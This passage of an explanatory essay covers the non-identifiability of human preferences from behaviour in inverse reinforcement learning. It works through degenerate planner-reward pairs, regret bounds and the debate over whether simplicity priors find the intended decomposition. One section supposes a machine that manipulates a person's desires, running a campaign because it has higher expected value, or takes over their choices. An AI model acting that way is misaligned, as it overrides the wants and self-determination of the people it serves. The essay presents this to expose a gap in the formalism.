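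The policy is therefore compatible with every reward function. If someone always takes the stairs, they may love stairs, hate them or not care. The policy rules out only those planners that never return π, whatever the reward function.

The theorem does not depend on a planner that ignores its input. Compatibility fixes the planner's output for only one reward function. With two states and two actions in each, there are four possible policies, and a compatible planner could return any of them for each of the other reward functions, so most compatible planners respond to their input.

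We can put the same point in terms of probability. To update our beliefs about R after seeing π, we need the probability of that behaviour given R:

P(π | R) = the sum over all planners p of P(π | R, p) × P(p).

We cannot calculate this until we supply P(p), our prior beliefs about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's claim that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

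### Degenerate and negated pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs that fit any policy π:

- **The indifferent pair.** The planner returns π for every input, and the reward function is 0 everywhere. The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- **The greedy pair.** The reward function, written R_π, gives 1 to the action that π prescribes in each state and 0 to every other action. The planner is greedy, meaning that it picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The person wants to do exactly what they do.
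- **The anti-greedy pair.** The reward function is −R_π, which gives −1 to the action that π prescribes and 0 to every other action. The planner picks the action with the *lowest* immediate reward. The person hates everything they do and always chooses it.

The indifferent pair corresponds to the all-laws model and the greedy pair to the all-conditions model. We can write down all three pairs once we know π, which will matter when we ask whether simplicity can rule them out.

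The anti-greedy pair is an example of a more general construction. For any planner p, define its negative −p by

−p(R) = p(−R).

The planner −p reverses the sign of the reward function it receives and then plans as p would. If we give it −R, the two reversals cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

So whenever (p, R) fits a policy, (−p, −R) fits it too. Negating the greedy pair gives the anti-greedy pair, and negating the intended decomposition gives the *negated pair*, which need not be degenerate. It can contain as much detail about the person as the intended decomposition does, with every want reversed. For example, if a chess player wins nearly every game, the intended decomposition is that they want to win and are good at chess, while the negated pair is that they want to lose and are terrible at making that happen.

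### Keeping the reward and replacing the planner

These pairs all predict the same behaviour, but the choice between them matters if we want to use the reward with a different planner. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong agreed with a reader who summarised the aim as learning a person's reward function and then applying a perfect planner to it. This amounts to a what-if question: what would this person do if they planned well?

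The questions about the grill and the launch codes changed a condition and kept the laws. Asking how to help the person replaces the planner p, which is a law, while the reward function R, a condition, stays the same. The answer is p*(R), where p* is the planner that returns the best policy for any reward function. The machine already has p(R), the person's actual policy, but p*(R) depends on R itself. Two planner-reward pairs can therefore predict the same behaviour and still give different answers about how to help.

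Armstrong makes a similar distinction in *Preferences as an instinctive stance*. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had described how we can predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Armstrong assigns preferences to people to find out what to satisfy, not to predict them better. The AI researcher Paul Christiano likewise advised people who work on inferring goals to pay particular attention to modelling mistakes and to the difficulty of finding a better policy than the one they are learning from.

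Economists ask the same counterfactual question. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes how they often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. The paper objects that this assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which it considers a poor model of a human being. If this is right, there may be no true R for the machine to find. *The econ within or the econ above* defends the practice by distinguishing procedural from structural rationality, and argues that an account based on structural rationality does not need an inner agent.

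### A person who watches TV before a deadline

Consider a person who has two kinds of day. On one there is a deadline, and on the other they are free. On both, they can work or watch TV, and their true rewards are:

| | Work | TV |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 1 | 0.3 |
| Free day | 0 | 0.5 |

The person watches TV on both days. Suppose they do so because their planner counts only a fifth of the reward of working, since the benefits of work come later. Before the deadline, work then counts as 0.2, less than the 0.3 for TV. On the free day, they would choose TV with or without this mistake.

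Over one day of each kind, the person gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The best policy is to work before the deadline and watch TV on the free day, for a total of 1.5. The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is the gap between the best possible total and the total that π gets:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

Here V*(R) is the highest total any policy can achieve under R, and V(π, R) is the total for π. The person's own regret is therefore 0.7.

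Suppose a machine chooses one of the compatible pairs, discards the planner and finds the best policy for the remaining reward function. The next table shows how well that policy performs under the person's true rewards.

| Reward function the machine optimises | Deadline | Free day | True reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | Work | TV | 1.5 | 0 |
| Greedy pair's reward | TV | TV | 0.8 | 0.7 |
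| Anti-greedy pair's reward | Work | Work | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Negated true reward | TV | Work | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Zero reward | Anything | Anything | 0.3 to 1.5 | 0 to 1.2 |

With the greedy pair, the machine copies the person, mistakes included, whatever the person's policy is. Under R_π, the reward at each step is at most 1, and the action that π prescribes always gets 1, so even a perfect planner can't do better than follow π. With the anti-greedy pair, the machine avoids whatever the person does. In this example that is better than copying them, because working before the deadline gains 0.7 and working on the free day loses only 0.5. If TV on the free day had been worth 0.9, copying would have been better.

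The negated reward leads to the worst of the four possible policies. The machine makes the person watch TV when they need to work and makes them work when they could relax. The zero reward gives no guidance, since every policy scores 0 under it. A machine that tossed a coin each day would get 0.9 on average, which is a regret of 0.6.

In the launch codes example, the all-laws model returned the actual history. Here, the greedy pair returns the actual behaviour, because we have replaced the planner and all the pair's information is in the reward. The indifferent pair has nothing left once we discard the planner, because all its content was there.

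The pairs also differ in what they imply the person is doing wrong. The next table shows how much reward the person loses each day under each pair's reward function.

| Pair | Loss before the deadline | Loss on the free day |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.7 | 0 |
| Negated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | 1 | 1 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 |

Under the intended pair, the person's mistake is watching TV before the deadline. Under the negated pair, watching TV then is the right choice, and the mistake is watching it on the free day. Both pairs specify in detail when the person goes wrong, unlike the degenerate pairs, each of which gives the same loss in every state.

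### A bound on the worst case

Perhaps a cautious machine could admit that it does not know the reward function and choose a policy that does reasonably well under all of them. There is a limit to how well this can work. Whatever policy π the machine follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

The left side is the machine's regret under the reward function that is worst for it. The maximum on the right is the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function. So every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that maximum.

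The TV example shows why. The person's actual policy has a regret of 0.7 under the true reward and 0.5 under the negated reward, which adds up to 1.2. The policy of working on both days has regrets of 0.5 and 0.7, which also add up to 1.2. The total is the same for every policy, because reversing the reward function turns the best policy into the worst:

1. Under R, the regret of π is the best total minus the total for π.
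2. Under −R, the regret of π is the total for π minus the worst total, with both totals measured by R.
3. When we add the two, the total for π cancels. What remains is the gap between the best and the worst policy under R, here 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2.

If two numbers add up to 1.2, at least one of them must be 0.6 or more. To get the general bound, we apply this reasoning to the reward function with the largest gap between its best and worst policies. The proof requires −R to be possible whenever R is, and by the first theorem the person's behaviour rules out neither.

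If the rewards for work and TV can be anything from −1 to 1 on each day, the largest possible regret is 2 a day, or 4 in total. Tossing a coin each day limits the worst-case regret to 2, and the bound implies that the machine can't reduce it further.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved the bound for a different problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their agents see rewards that a faulty sensor or a software bug may have altered. For instance, a household robot's sensor might short-circuit in the shower and give the maximum reading. If the corruption could take any form, the robot cannot tell whether the shower reading is false and the reading for baking cakes is genuine, or the other way round. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper pointed out that the planner plays the same part as the corruption, since both stand between the true reward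 and what the machine observes. The reviewer saw little novelty in applying the bound to human preferences and thought the paper's main contribution was its argument about simplicity.

The problem can arise even when an agent considers only two reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states, where each function gives reward only in a different one. The best the agent can do is alternate between the states, which loses half the attainable reward whichever function is correct.

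The bound applies to the worst case, so it does not show that a machine is likely to do badly. If we thought it very unlikely that people want the opposite of what they seem to want, the expected regret could be small. But that belief would be an assumption about people that the policy alone does not support.

### Ambiguities that more environments can remove

Researchers knew long before 2018 that behaviour does not determine a unique reward function. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the known ambiguities into representational and experimental ones.

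A representational ambiguity concerns only how we write the reward function down. Adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change which policies are best. For example, we can record a person's rewards in either dollars or cents. Multiplying by −1 does matter, because it reverses the order of all the options. Amin and Singh also count constant rewards as a representational ambiguity. If every outcome is worth the same, any behaviour is optimal, so no experiment can rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything.

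An experimental ambiguity arises when an environment does not offer the choices that would tell two reward functions apart. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest route to a square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps another square, *y*, is slightly rewarding too and the agent passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest route. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, then *y* must be rewarding.

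For an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will, Amin and Singh give a method that removes all the experimental ambiguity:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose between the two in each pair. Repeat with the winners until only the best state is left, and find the worst state in a similar way.
2. For every other state, let the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Adjust the odds until the agent is close to indifferent.

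Suppose the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0. An agent that is indifferent between staying in its current state and taking a 70% chance of the best state and a 30% chance of the worst must value its current state at 0.7. The experimenter can test many states at once, so about 20 experiments are enough to measure the rewards of 100 states to within 0.01.

Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, and they also studied an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. In their simulations, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even with the best single maze, the error on the worst-estimated square averaged more than 5.

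All of this assumes that the agent chooses optimally. Someone who treats a 70% chance as if it were 90% will be indifferent between the gamble and a state that is worth 0.9 to them, but the method will record that state's value as 0.7. Without knowing how the person handles probabilities, we cannot tell whether the state is worth 0.7 or 0.9 to them.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that observing the policy in more environments, however many, cannot resolve the ambiguity. Each new environment adds states to the policy, but the first theorem still applies to the longer policy. We can extend the greedy pair by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in the new states. The negated pair needs no extension, because −p(−R) equals p(R) by definition, so it makes the same predictions as the intended decomposition in every environment.

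### When a machine changes the person

The policy covers every state, including those in which somebody has drugged, deceived or brainwashed the person. We would not normally say that such a person is doing what they want, but their behaviour alone does not show that they are not.

Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a simple agent that presses one button, say the left one, turn after turn. An outside observer has a switch that makes it press the right button instead, and flipping the switch again returns it to the left. There are at least three natural candidates for its reward function:

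- It wants to press the left button, and the switch overrides its wishes, like coercive brain surgery.
- It wants to press the right button, and the switch frees it to do so, like a release from tiresome social obligations.
- It wants to press the left button when the switch is off and the right button when it is on, so it is always rational and the switch changes its tastes.

We know everything about how this agent works, and that still does not tell us which description is right.

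In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same reasoning to a machine that can manipulate a person. The machine can leave the person alone, in which case they behave optimally for their original reward function, or it can pick a new reward function and make them behave optimally for that one. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two planners, one that is always rational and one that is rational only if the machine leaves the person alone, and two reward functions, one that stays the same and one that switches to the machine's choice under manipulation.

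| Planner | Reward function | Account of the manipulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Always rational | Switches | Has new wants and pursues them rationally |
| Rational only if left alone | Switches | Has lost control, but happens to do exactly what serves the new wants |
| Rational only if left alone | Stays the same | Has the same wants as before and no longer acts on them |

The remaining combination, a person who is always rational and whose wants stay the same, does not fit the person's behaviour, because such a person would behave the same way with or without manipulation. The other three fit everything the person does, but the machine overrides what the person wants only in the last. A company that runs manipulative adverts and concludes from its sales that customers love the product has chosen the first of these three.

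Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding in terms of regret. Given a compatible pair (p, R), a machine's action overrides the person's reward function if it leads to a situation in which the person's behaviour has high regret under R. Suppose someone has the rewards from the TV example and plans well, so they would get 1.5 if left alone. A machine manipulates them into watching TV before the deadline and working on the free day. They now get 0.3 by their original rewards, a regret of 1.2, so the machine has overridden those rewards. They have no regret under the reward function that the machine chose for them.

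A machine that is nearly certain of the right account may still choose to manipulate. Suppose a shopper's usual purchases are worth 10 to them. A machine could run a campaign that makes them spend everything on collectible cards, which would be worth 9 by their original rewards. The machine thinks there is a 99% chance that the original rewards would still be the right ones after the campaign, and a 1% chance that the shopper would truly come to value the cards at 200. Leaving the shopper alone has a value of 10 in both cases. The campaign has an expected value of

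0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200 = 10.91.

The machine therefore runs the campaign. It can choose which desires to instil, so it can look for ones that are very easy to satisfy and that cause little loss as measured by the original rewards.

If the person already makes mistakes, the machine has a reason to take over even when it is certain of their reward function. The person who watches TV on both days gets 0.8, and a machine that controlled their behaviour could get them 1.5. Armstrong and Mindermann's definition does not count this takeover as overriding, because the person's new behaviour has no regret under R. It does count leaving the person alone as overriding, if we regard a regret of 0.7 as high. The definition has no neutral baseline, so failing to make somebody perfectly rational can count as an override. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture ideas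 such as mental integrity and self-determination. Regret depends only on how well things go for the person by R, not on whether the person or the machine made the decision.

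## Testing whether simplicity picks the right decomposition

A person's behaviour fits every reward function if we can choose the planner freely, but nobody seriously believes that a person hates everything they do and always chooses what they hate. Such accounts may be needlessly complicated. Many "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning show that data alone cannot favour one method or hypothesis over another, and researchers usually get around this by giving simple hypotheses more weight. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this also works for planners and rewards, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity.

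K(p, R) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs both the planner p and the reward function R. A standard way to turn these lengths into prior probabilities is to weight each pair (p, R) by 2 to the power −K(p, R), so each extra bit halves the pair's prior probability.

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the degenerate pairs are always among the simplest that fit, and that any pair people would call reasonable is much more complex. Their case against Occam's razor depends on both claims, but they proved only the first and conjectured the second.

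### Building a degenerate pair from any other pair

Take the shortest program that outputs a pair compatible with the policy π. We don't need to know what the pair is like. We can extend the program as follows:

1. Apply the planner to the reward function. The result is π, because the pair is compatible.
2. Write a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.
3. Attach a reward function that is 0 everywhere.

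The longer program outputs the indifferent pair. To get the greedy pair, we keep step 1, write a reward function that rewards only the actions π prescribes, and attach the greedy planner, which is a short loop in most programming languages. Reversing the signs in both the reward function and the planner gives the anti-greedy pair.

Let c be the largest number of bits that any of these constructions can add. Each degenerate pair then satisfies

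K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c.

The degenerate pairs are compatible with π, so none of them can be simpler than the simplest compatible pair. All three are therefore within c bits of it. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 7.

A language is *c-reasonable* if the constructions never add more than c bits, so the result depends on c being small in any language we would want to use. That assumption is hard to dispute, since the constructions only apply functions, loop through actions and change signs.

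Proposition 8 compares (p, R) with the negated pair (−p, −R). Reversing both signs adds at most c bits of complexity, and reversing them again restores the original pair, so the two complexities differ by at most c.

An indifferent planner need not be far more complex than an account in terms of goals, because it can generate π with any program instead of storing an enormous table of states and actions. Suppose the shortest account of a chess player is that they want to win and look five moves ahead. An indifferent planner can find the same moves by looking five moves ahead for a win. It is still indifferent because the goal of winning is part of the planner, which returns the same moves whatever reward function we give it.

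### The same construction for laws and conditions

Kokotajlo pointed out that the proof does not depend on anything special about people. In the simplest decomposition of a history E into laws L and conditions C, running L on C produces E. A few more bits turn E into either the all-laws model or the all-conditions model, so both are only slightly more complex than the simplest decomposition.

Suppose the history is 1,000 numbers long, starting with 3 and doubling each time. Written in binary, the list has 501,500 digits, but a program of perhaps a few hundred bits can print it. The all-laws model can use that program too. Its law is "Whatever the input, start with 3 and double 999 times." This law contains the doubling rule, but if we change the input to 5, the output still begins with 3.

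When the history is short, a plain list may be the simplest description. The numbers 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 have only 20 binary digits in total, so listing them could take fewer bits than writing a loop to generate them. A participant in the 2019 exchange made the same point about factorials, which are simpler to list than to generate with a rule until the list is long enough.

Simplicity is a better test for rejecting some other rivals. The law "Double each time if the start is 3; otherwise repeat the start" takes extra bits to encode its exception, which isn't needed to fit the history. More complicated exceptions take more bits. The degenerate models are harder to reject because they need so few extra bits.

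### What a few bits are worth

Armstrong and Mindermann say that two pairs have "comparable complexity" if they are within c bits of each other. But a difference of 20 bits means prior odds of 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. Proposition 7 does not rule out that the intended pair is the simplest and each degenerate pair needs 20 more bits, in which case Occam's razor would strongly favour the intended pair.

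We can build the degenerate pairs from the intended pair, so the intended pair can be at most c bits shorter than any of them. There is no such limit on how much longer it can be. If the simplest compatible pair is 1,000 bits shorter than the intended pair, each degenerate pair is at least 1,000 − c bits shorter than the intended pair.

The odds also depend on the programming language. In ordinary prediction, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. Suppose a false hypothesis has a 20-bit advantage in one language, but the true hypothesis assigns twice as much probability to each new observation. After 20 observations the two are equally probable, and after 30 the true one is about 1,000 times as probable.

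Compatible pairs assign the same probability to everything the person does, so no observation of behaviour can change the odds between them. If the language gives the wrong pair a 20-bit advantage, that pair will keep the advantage however long we observe the person.

The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment can change the relative probability of the angel theory and Einstein's. Angels could push particles in many ways, so the version that happens to imitate general relativity gets only a small share of the probability of all angel theories. In physics the choice hardly matters, because both theories make the same predictions. But two accounts of a person's preferences that predict the same behaviour can lead to very different results if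 we build a machine to satisfy them.

The post also claims that the simplest explanation of human behaviour is that people are always fully rational. But Proposition 7 shows only that this explanation is within c bits of the simplest.

### Why the reasonable pair might be more complex

In Conjecture 9, Armstrong and Mindermann propose that the complexity of a reasonable pair is not close to the minimum for pairs that fit the policy. They call a pair reasonable if it is compatible with human judgements about rationality. They did not try to define this formally, because a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem, but they gave three informal arguments for the conjecture.

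**Human irrationality is complicated.** In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for various goods. This influence of an irrelevant number on a judgement is called *anchoring*. A reasonable pair has to include the size of the effect for each person and product, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. We can use the pair to calculate the person's regret in every state, so the pair must contain a lot of numerical detail about mistakes. People can easily judge each other's mistakes, but those judgements may still be hard to write as a program.

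**Judgements of rationality depend on who makes them.** In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. A decomposition therefore contains information about the person who made it that isn't in the policy.

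People have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple, agreed procedure for inferring preferences from behaviour. Economists often assume that people choose what they want, but someone who fails to achieve a goal did not necessarily want to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this lack of success as evidence, though not proof, that the reasonable pair is complicated even when we know the policy.

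### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

Kokotajlo thought that these arguments would also count against Occam's razor in physics. The laws and initial conditions of the universe are also complicated, they contain information that the history of events does not, and physicists have not finished finding them. Yet he expected most philosophers of science to reject that case against Occam's razor.

He described an alternative, the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*, in which the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. Proposition 7 is consistent with this. If the hypothesis is true, the degenerate pairs are slightly more complex than the intended pair, and a search for the shortest program will find the intended pair first.

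Kokotajlo argued that the three arguments did little to refute the hypothesis, though he did not claim it was true and suspected that Occam's razor was insufficient for other reasons. The complexity of human biases does not show that the intended pair is more complex than its rivals, because every program that reproduces human behaviour has to be complex. He also denied that a pair must be more complex than the policy because it contains more information. The phrase "twenty 9s" is shorter than the number written out in full, even though it also contains the spelling of "twenty". As for the lack of a simple method, physicists' failure to finish physics does not show that a search through every possible program in order of length would fail, because physicists do not search that way.

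People sometimes seem to infer motives by looking for the simplest explanation. Kokotajlo imagined someone who claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives where others can see, and chooses ineffective charities. This person may really care, with a separate excuse for each failing, or may just want to seem to care, which would explain all three. Many of us would choose the second, simpler explanation. But both explanations already rely on familiar ideas about what people want and how they fall short, so the example does not show that simplicity would lead us to those ideas.

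### Do biases add information?

Armstrong replied by comparing the pairs to compressed files. Suppose one file unzips to a picture, and another to the same picture plus a second, detailed one. If the second picture is at least partly independent of the first, the second file must be larger. The shared picture represents the person's policy, and the extra picture their biases. A degenerate pair contains almost no information about biases, so it corresponds to the smaller file. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* gives a shorter version, in which biases and preferences together contain more information than the whole policy.

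Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the hypothesis is false, and a standard result from information theory shows why. Let b be a function that gives the person's bias in every state, let π\* be the shortest program for the policy, and let K(b | π\*) be the number of extra bits needed to produce b once we have π\*. Then, ignoring a fixed number of bits,

K(π, b) = K(π) + K(b | π\*).

We can calculate both the policy and the biases from the intended pair. By a rule that Vitányi gives for any two objects in *Meaningful Information*, the pair's complexity must therefore be at least K(π) + K(b | π\*), again ignoring a fixed number of bits. Armstrong's argument works if the last term is large. But if the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, the shortest program for the policy already contains the intended planner and reward function. We can calculate the biases from those, so the last term is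 small.

Armstrong accepted that there might be a simple way to get from the policy to the biases, but he counted our failure to find one as evidence against it. This evidence seems weak, because one simple method would be to find the shortest program for the policy and take it apart. Nobody can do that for a person, and no algorithm can find shortest programs in general. So we can't infer much about whether this method would work from our failure to carry it out.

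The hypothesis still requires the shortest program for a person's behaviour to be organised as a planner acting on a reward function, which would be surprising. If the shortest program instead simulates neurons, the indifferent pair needs only a few more bits than that program, while the intended pair also has to specify which features of the simulation count as wants and which as mistakes. One commenter in the exchange thought that physics might really work by simple laws that apply to any starting state, but would be "astonished" if a reward function in people's heads drove what they did. Kokotajlo also expected the simplest account of a person to have many components, leaving people to argue about which ones a machine should serve and which it should improve on.

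The variation in people's judgements is also a more serious problem for the hypothesis than the complexity of their biases. Suppose dividing someone's behaviour requires 100 independent yes-or-no judgements about what counts as a mistake, and reasonable people could make each one either way. There are then 2¹⁰⁰ reasonable pairs, and specifying one takes on average about 100 bits beyond those needed for the policy. Simplicity might favour one set of judgements, but that set can't match everyone's. How much this matters depends on whether the different pairs would lead a machine to act differently.

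### Can simplicity reject the negated pair?

Armstrong also argued that even if we ignore biases, Occam's razor cannot distinguish the intended pair from its negative, because the two are so close in complexity. Kokotajlo answered that we can take any theory in any field and add reversals that cancel each other out. If that defeated Occam's razor here, it would defeat it everywhere, yet Occam's razor clearly works in other fields. Armstrong took its success in those fields as a sign that preferences are different.

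Kokotajlo's answer works when the reversals add bits. But the negated pair need not be longer than the original. A program could need the same number of bits whether it stores a penalty of 1 or a reward of 1 for losing a chess game, and whether its planner looks for the highest total or the lowest. Proposition 8 limits the gap between the two pairs, but it does not show whether there is a gap or which pair is simpler.

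Physicists have a similar choice. They could call the electron's charge positive and the proton's negative, and their equations would predict the same forces and motion. Simplicity does not settle which sign to use, but physicists don't need it to. The sign of a reward function does matter, because we want to give that function to a different planner.

### Many decompositions of similar complexity

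The commenter who doubted that people have a reward function in their heads also thought that many decompositions, perhaps a very large number N, would be about as simple as the correct one. If nothing else connects simplicity with correctness, the chance that the correct decomposition is the simplest is about 1/N. The commenter could see why someone would equate the simplest theory with the correct one in physics, given unlimited data, but thought this was plainly false for planners and rewards.

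Kokotajlo replied that similar complexity is different from equal complexity. We can always add a small twist to a theory T to get a new theory T\*, but a search that goes through theories in order of length will find T first. This is a good answer for rivals that we can only build by modifying the intended pair, but it doesn't help with rivals that have short programs of their own, such as one that simulates neurons.

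The number of rivals can matter even when each is longer than the intended pair. If we divide probability among all the pairs instead of choosing the shortest, a million rivals that each need 20 more bits together have about as much probability as the intended pair, while a thousand such rivals have about a thousandth as much.

Armstrong noted that it takes only two bits of information to exclude the known degenerate pairs, but he expected others that are almost as degenerate to take their place. He thought that if we kept adding information to exclude those as well, we would end up specifying the intended pair by hand. Kokotajlo replied that if the intended pair is the simplest, we can ignore all of these rivals too.

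### Where the model ends and the data begin

Information theorists face a related problem when they try to separate the structure in data from the noise. A *two-part code* describes data by giving a model and then the extra information needed to reproduce the data exactly. Vitányi's example is a series of astronomical observations. The model contains the laws of gravity and the settings for the observations, and the extra information records the measurement errors.

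The shortest two-part code for data x has the same length as the shortest program for x, up to a fixed number of bits:

K(x) = the minimum over models T of K(T) + K(x | T).

Here K(x | T) is the number of extra bits needed to produce x once we have the model. The formula adds the lengths of the two parts, so moving information from one part to the other can leave the total almost unchanged. The 1,000 doubling numbers have at least three short codes:

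| Model | Extra information |
|---|---|
| Whatever the input, start with 3 and double 999 times | None |
| Start with the input and double 999 times | 3 |
| Run the input as a program | "Start with 3 and double 999 times" |

The total lengths are similar, but only the second code matches the intended decomposition, with the doubling rule in the model and the starting number in the input. The first is the all-laws model. The third resembles the all-conditions model, because all the information about this history is in the input. If we replace the 3 in that input with a 5, we still get the right answer, but only because we chose to leave the rest of the input alone, since nothing in the model marks the doubling rule as a law to hold fixed.

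The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov suggested choosing the simplest model among those whose two-part codes are about as short as possible. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) explains this method, in which the complexity of the chosen model is called the *sophistication* of the data. For a long series of coin tosses, the simplest such model returns its input. The series is complex, but its sophistication is close to zero because it is all noise.

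This rule fails if we allow the model "Run the input as a program". That model is short and works for any data, so all data would have a sophistication close to zero. Vitányi therefore allows only models that produce an output for every input, and that model doesn't, because some programs never stop. With this restriction, some strings have almost all their information in the model.

The restriction does not guarantee that we will find the intended laws. The theory's results hold only up to a fixed number of bits, and a law as short as "double the input" may take fewer bits than that. *Two problems for sophistication* (2015) finds many existing definitions unsound and suggests there may be no objective way to measure how much of the information in data is structure. In practice, we also cannot confirm that a code is close to the shortest possible. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) points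 out that this is true even for a record of coin tosses, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

Applying Kolmogorov's rule to behaviour can make things worse. Suppose we treat the planner as the model and the reward function as the extra information, and measure the complexity of each by the length of its shortest program. The greedy planner is a short loop, so a preference for simple models favours the greedy pair. A preference for simple reward functions favours the indifferent pair, whose reward function is 0 everywhere.

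Some people have suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward function should have similar complexity. That would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But we could then use the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others, choosing the states so that the planner and the reward function each contain about half the information. The combined pair would pass the test but be no more informative about what the person wants than the degenerate pairs.

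### Choosing the language

Any decomposition looks simple in a language that has a short name for it. David Lewis, whose theory of counterfactuals relied on small miracles, faced the same problem in his theory of laws. He held that the laws of nature are the regularities in whichever true system best combines simplicity with strength (how informative it is about the world).

In 1983 Lewis described how a trivial system could win this contest. For any true theory, however long, one can invent a predicate F that applies to things only in worlds where the theory is true. The single axiom "Everything is F" then implies everything the theory implies. If the theory is a complete history of the universe, the axiom is equivalent to the all-laws model, and every fact about history becomes a law.

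Lewis's solution was to compare systems only in a language whose basic predicates refer to *natural* properties, which mark real similarities between things, as mass and charge seem to do. A definition of F in those terms would be as long as the theory it replaces, so the trivial system would no longer be simple.

A fixed programming language gives us some of the same protection, because a program that uses F has to define it, and the definition adds to the program's length. But someone still has to choose the language, and we have no direct way to tell which properties are natural. We usually decide which properties are fundamental by looking for theories that explain a lot from few assumptions, and this already requires a judgement about simplicity.

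For human preferences, the language might need short terms for wanting, being mistaken and being manipulated. Armstrong believes that the division into preferences and rationality feels simple to us because we have a *theory of mind*, an ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others, and cannot easily turn it off. If we built this ability into the language, the intended pair could become very short, and Conjecture 9 might be false in that language. Proposition 7 would still hold as long as the basic constructions remained short, so the degenerate pairs would still be only slightly longer. But we would have put our judgements about people into the language before measuring simplicity.

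*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. It quotes Sterkenburg's defence of Occam's razor, which is based on statistical learning theory and does not assume that the truth is simple. Roughly, learning theory shows that if we choose from a limited set of hypotheses, we are less likely to pick one that fits past data by luck and then predicts badly. This is a good reason to prefer simplicity when we have seen only part of a history. But once we have the complete policy, every compatible pair predicts it perfectly, so we need another reason to prefer the simplest.

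### Counting running time as well as length

A *speed prior* favours programs that are fast as well as short. Kokotajlo thought that something like this would suit a finite mind better than Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time. He imagined a simple universe whose inhabitants simulate ours and write out his policy. A program that runs that universe until the policy appears, then reads it, could be a very short description of his behaviour, but it would take an enormous amount of time to run.

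Speed priors do not exclude the indifferent pair, because its planner can run the policy directly and so takes about as long as the policy itself. The greedy pair looks slower, because its planner has to run the policy once to score each action, or ten times if there are ten possible actions. One measure of complexity adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so a tenfold slowdown adds only about 3.3 bits. Another adds the running time itself, so the increase could be large.

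Armstrong and Mindermann avoid even that extra computation by letting the planner read the reward function's source code. The planner detects that the code only checks which action the policy would choose, so it runs the policy once. A version of Proposition 7 therefore holds for both measures. Kokotajlo replied that the intended pair might still be the simplest under a speed prior, just as it might be under Kolmogorov complexity. The commenter who expected many equally simple decompositions doubted that a speed prior would help much.

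*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result but suggests that a different kind of prior may avoid the problem, one that favours planners that make good use of limited time and memory. This idea is known as *resource rationality*. Such a prior also accounts for the time and memory that thinking takes, but unlike a preference for short or fast programs, it assumes something about how people pursue their goals.

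## Using repetition and experiment to find the laws

Physicists don't have to rely on simplicity alone to separate laws from conditions, because they see the same laws at work many times and can set up new cases. The doubling law, for example, applies one step at a time, so the series 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 contains four uses of it. The notation E = L(C) obscures this repetition because it treats L as a function that turns the conditions into the whole history at once, so that each history contains only one use of L. A participant in the 2019 exchange about Kokotajlo's argument instead described laws as functions from events to later events, with a history supplying many examples of their inputs and outputs.

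### One rule for every step

Suppose we accept only rules that take the current number and return the next one, and that get all four steps right. "E happens" fails because it doesn't take a number and return another. The all-conditions model's law fails because it returns its input unchanged, which would give 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. The requirement therefore excludes both degenerate models as we first wrote them.

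This method works only if the rule cannot depend on the time. Otherwise, a rule such as "give 6 at the first step, 12 at the second, and so on" would bring back the all-laws model. But this restriction is an assumption about the system, and it can be false. If a technician is adding cells to the dish on a fixed schedule, the true law depends on the time, and we would have excluded it.

A lookup table passes even without a clock:

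| Current number | Next number |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 |
| 12 | 24 |
| 24 | 48 |

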